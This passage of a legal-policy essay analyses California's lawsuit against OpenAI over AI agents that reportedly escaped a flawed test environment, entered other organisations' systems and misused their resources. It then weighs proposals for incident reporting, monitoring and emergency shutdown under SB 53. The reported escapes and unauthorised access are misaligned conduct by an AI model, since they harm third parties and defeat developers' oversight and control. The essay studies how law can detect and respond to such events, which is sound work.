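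The other two are possible. If the agents had taken Europeans' personal data, a regulator could look for a breach of data protection law. Cleaning up hacked servers might count as serious harm to property if it cost enough, though the Act gives no figure. The Act also may not apply, because the model was unreleased and the Act generally excludes testing before a model reaches the market.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice deals with the problem more directly. It lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate kind of incident, whether or not anyone is injured, with a deadline of five days from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The federal FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident has four triggers, three of which require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

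### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under two laws that have no casualty threshold. He alleges that the company misled people about its safeguards and let its agents enter other organisations' systems, in breach of the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also alleges a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

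The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, the complaint says, OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably, deliberately removed protections from them during training and experiments, and used a flawed test environment. In the weeks before the attack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The complaint adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

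This is close to the question in Osman v. United Kingdom, where judges asked what the police knew or ought to have known before a shooting. The Osman family lost on that point, partly because warning signs look clearer in hindsight. The alleged earlier escapes are Bonta's best answer to the same objection, since OpenAI could have seen them before the attack. If he can't prove them, he has to rely much more on every large developer's general knowledge that such models are dangerous.

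OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He also said the suit singled OpenAI out. The company had earlier called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly ten years, as California points out in its complaint, although the phrase "warning shot" suggests an event nobody had seen before.

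Bonta wants the court to order changes to how the company works and to make it restore money gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. At that rate, 80 violations would cost the two named defendants only $400,000 in total. But California judges have sometimes counted one violation for every person a business misled. If a million people read a false promise about safety, the penalty could in theory reach $2.5 billion for each defendant. SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million is much more predictable.

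IBTimes UK describes no claim under SB 53 itself. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute to show that a practice was unlawful. If OpenAI failed to follow its published safety framework, that might be such a breach. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, but the claim that OpenAI misled people about them doesn't depend on SB 53.

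### What an old law gains and loses

The older laws reach conduct that SB 53 doesn't cover. Bonta doesn't have to show that anybody was hurt, that a model passed a computation threshold, or that it practised deception. A judge can also tailor an order to the problem, such as by requiring independent monitoring of tests, which SB 53 doesn't provide for. Florida had already used the same approach in June in its suit over ChatGPT, which includes a public nuisance claim among ten counts, as The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports.

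Nobody can be sure whether an old law covers a harm it doesn't describe until a court decides. California courts applied the state's nuisance law to three companies that had promoted lead paint decades earlier. A judge ordered them to pay $1.15 billion to make homes safe, and they settled for $305 million after an appeals court narrowed the order. But in 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law didn't cover the sale of products and that the legislature should deal with the problem.

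OpenAI's case differs from both because the alleged harm came from what the company did in its own tests. That is closer to a traditional nuisance, such as a factory that lets its fumes drift over a town. But unlike the town's residents, nearly all the people Bonta wants to protect have so far suffered no harm. California argues that the possible harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, so the judge will have to assess a future risk. The 80 admitted losses of control should help show that more are likely, but not how bad they would be.

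Lawsuits are also slow. The first county in the lead paint case filed in 2000, and the case settled in 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but a lawsuit is unlikely to produce general rules for testing frontier models within a year or two.

A lawsuit is also a clumsy way to get information. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with published material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies being uncooperative. A statute that required a short report after each loss of control would have prevented much of that dispute.

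### Adding the missing incidents

In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked legislators to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". It defined these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's own controls.

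The word "could" is an improvement because monitoring would look for dangerous conduct before anyone is harmed. Monitoring also addresses late discovery, which a shorter deadline can't. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, and OpenAI says it discovered the July attack only when the victim told it.

The proposed definition follows the July attack rather closely. An agent that deleted a hospital's files without reading them, or quietly used another company's computers for a week, might compromise nothing confidential and so fall outside it. The passages Engadget quotes require the developer to monitor for incidents but not to report them to the state. OpenAI would probably have to do much of this monitoring anyway after July, so the amendment would cost it less than it would cost a rival that had not started.

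On 18 November, Newsom's administration published a broader set of recommendations. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the recommendations would expand the range of incidents that developers must report and shorten the normal deadline to 48 hours. Developers would have to show that they can shut down a model in an emergency. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, a source of danger that SB 53 doesn't mention. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

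State officials could also order an immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to stop it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the danger passed.

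The reference to losing human control matters most for harms that nobody described. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, a judge could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or very large losses. California's proposal, as reported, would let officials act on a serious risk that a model was getting out of control, without having to predict what it would do next. An attack like July's would probably meet that test while it was under way. But officials would have to know about it in time, and in July even OpenAI apparently didn't.

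None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). If the bill only lists more kinds of incident, it will still leave out harms that legislators did not anticipate.

### General clauses and powers to add

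American drug law deals with that problem in two ways. Congress lists banned drugs, and chemists alter molecules slightly to make drugs that aren't on the list. Since the 1980s, the government has been able to add a dangerous new substance to the list temporarily, without waiting for the usual scientific review. Congress also passed a general clause in 1986 that covers substances "substantially similar" to listed ones. Temporary listing makes it clear what is banned, but it takes weeks or months. The general clause applies immediately, though a seller and a prosecutor can disagree in good faith about whether two molecules are similar.

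Nobody in California has an equivalent power over SB 53's definitions. An early draft would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In the enacted version, the Department of Technology can only advise the legislature. An amendment could let the Office of Emergency Services add a new kind of reportable incident, which would lapse after two years unless the legislature confirmed it. The office could then respond within weeks to an event like the July attack, and the legislature would keep the final decision.

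The alternative is a general clause at the end of the list that could cover "any other event in which a frontier model acts outside its developer's control and which suggests a serious danger to the public". The reasoning in Acosta would help a court interpret it. The listed incidents all involve a developer losing control of a model or its weights, or serious harm from a model, so a chatbot that gave someone bad tax advice would not be similar enough to qualify.

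*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, offers some support for open wording. It describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument applies well to a duty to report, but much less well to a duty backed by a heavy fine or a shutdown.

### How open a clause can be

People are entitled to know what the law requires before the state punishes them, a principle American lawyers call fair notice. In FCC v. Fox (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside findings that two broadcasters had aired indecent material, because the regulator had tightened its policy on brief swearing and nudity after the broadcasts. That lack of notice was enough to decide the case, so the Court didn't rule on whether the new policy was too vague.

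Another of the court's decisions, Johnson v. United States (2015), is a closer warning for AI rules. It concerned a federal law that imposed long sentences on people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The law listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The court struck down that general clause. Justice Scalia objected that judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime, estimate its danger, and decide how much danger was enough, with no guidance on any of these steps.

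An AI statute that punished developers for any model posing "a serious potential risk" would invite the same criticism. But Scalia also wrote that judges could properly apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what somebody had actually done. A clause that has courts decide whether the July attack showed a serious danger is therefore much safer from this criticism than one that has them assess the dangers of a typical frontier model. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses than in criminal laws.

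Lack of fair notice would be a weak defence for a company that hid an obvious escape, since any developer can tell that 700 agents attacking another company is serious. The defence is stronger in unclear cases, such as an agent that sent a few unexpected requests to an outside server and stopped. A drafter can allow for this by requiring reports under a general clause but not penalising reasonable mistakes about what it covers. Once the state publishes a decision that a kind of event must be reported, developers would have notice, and those who later fail to report such an event could face the full penalty.

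The main drawback of such a clause would be unnecessary reports. If ten developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, the Office of Emergency Services would receive about 15 reports a week. A small team of specialists could read those if California paid for one.
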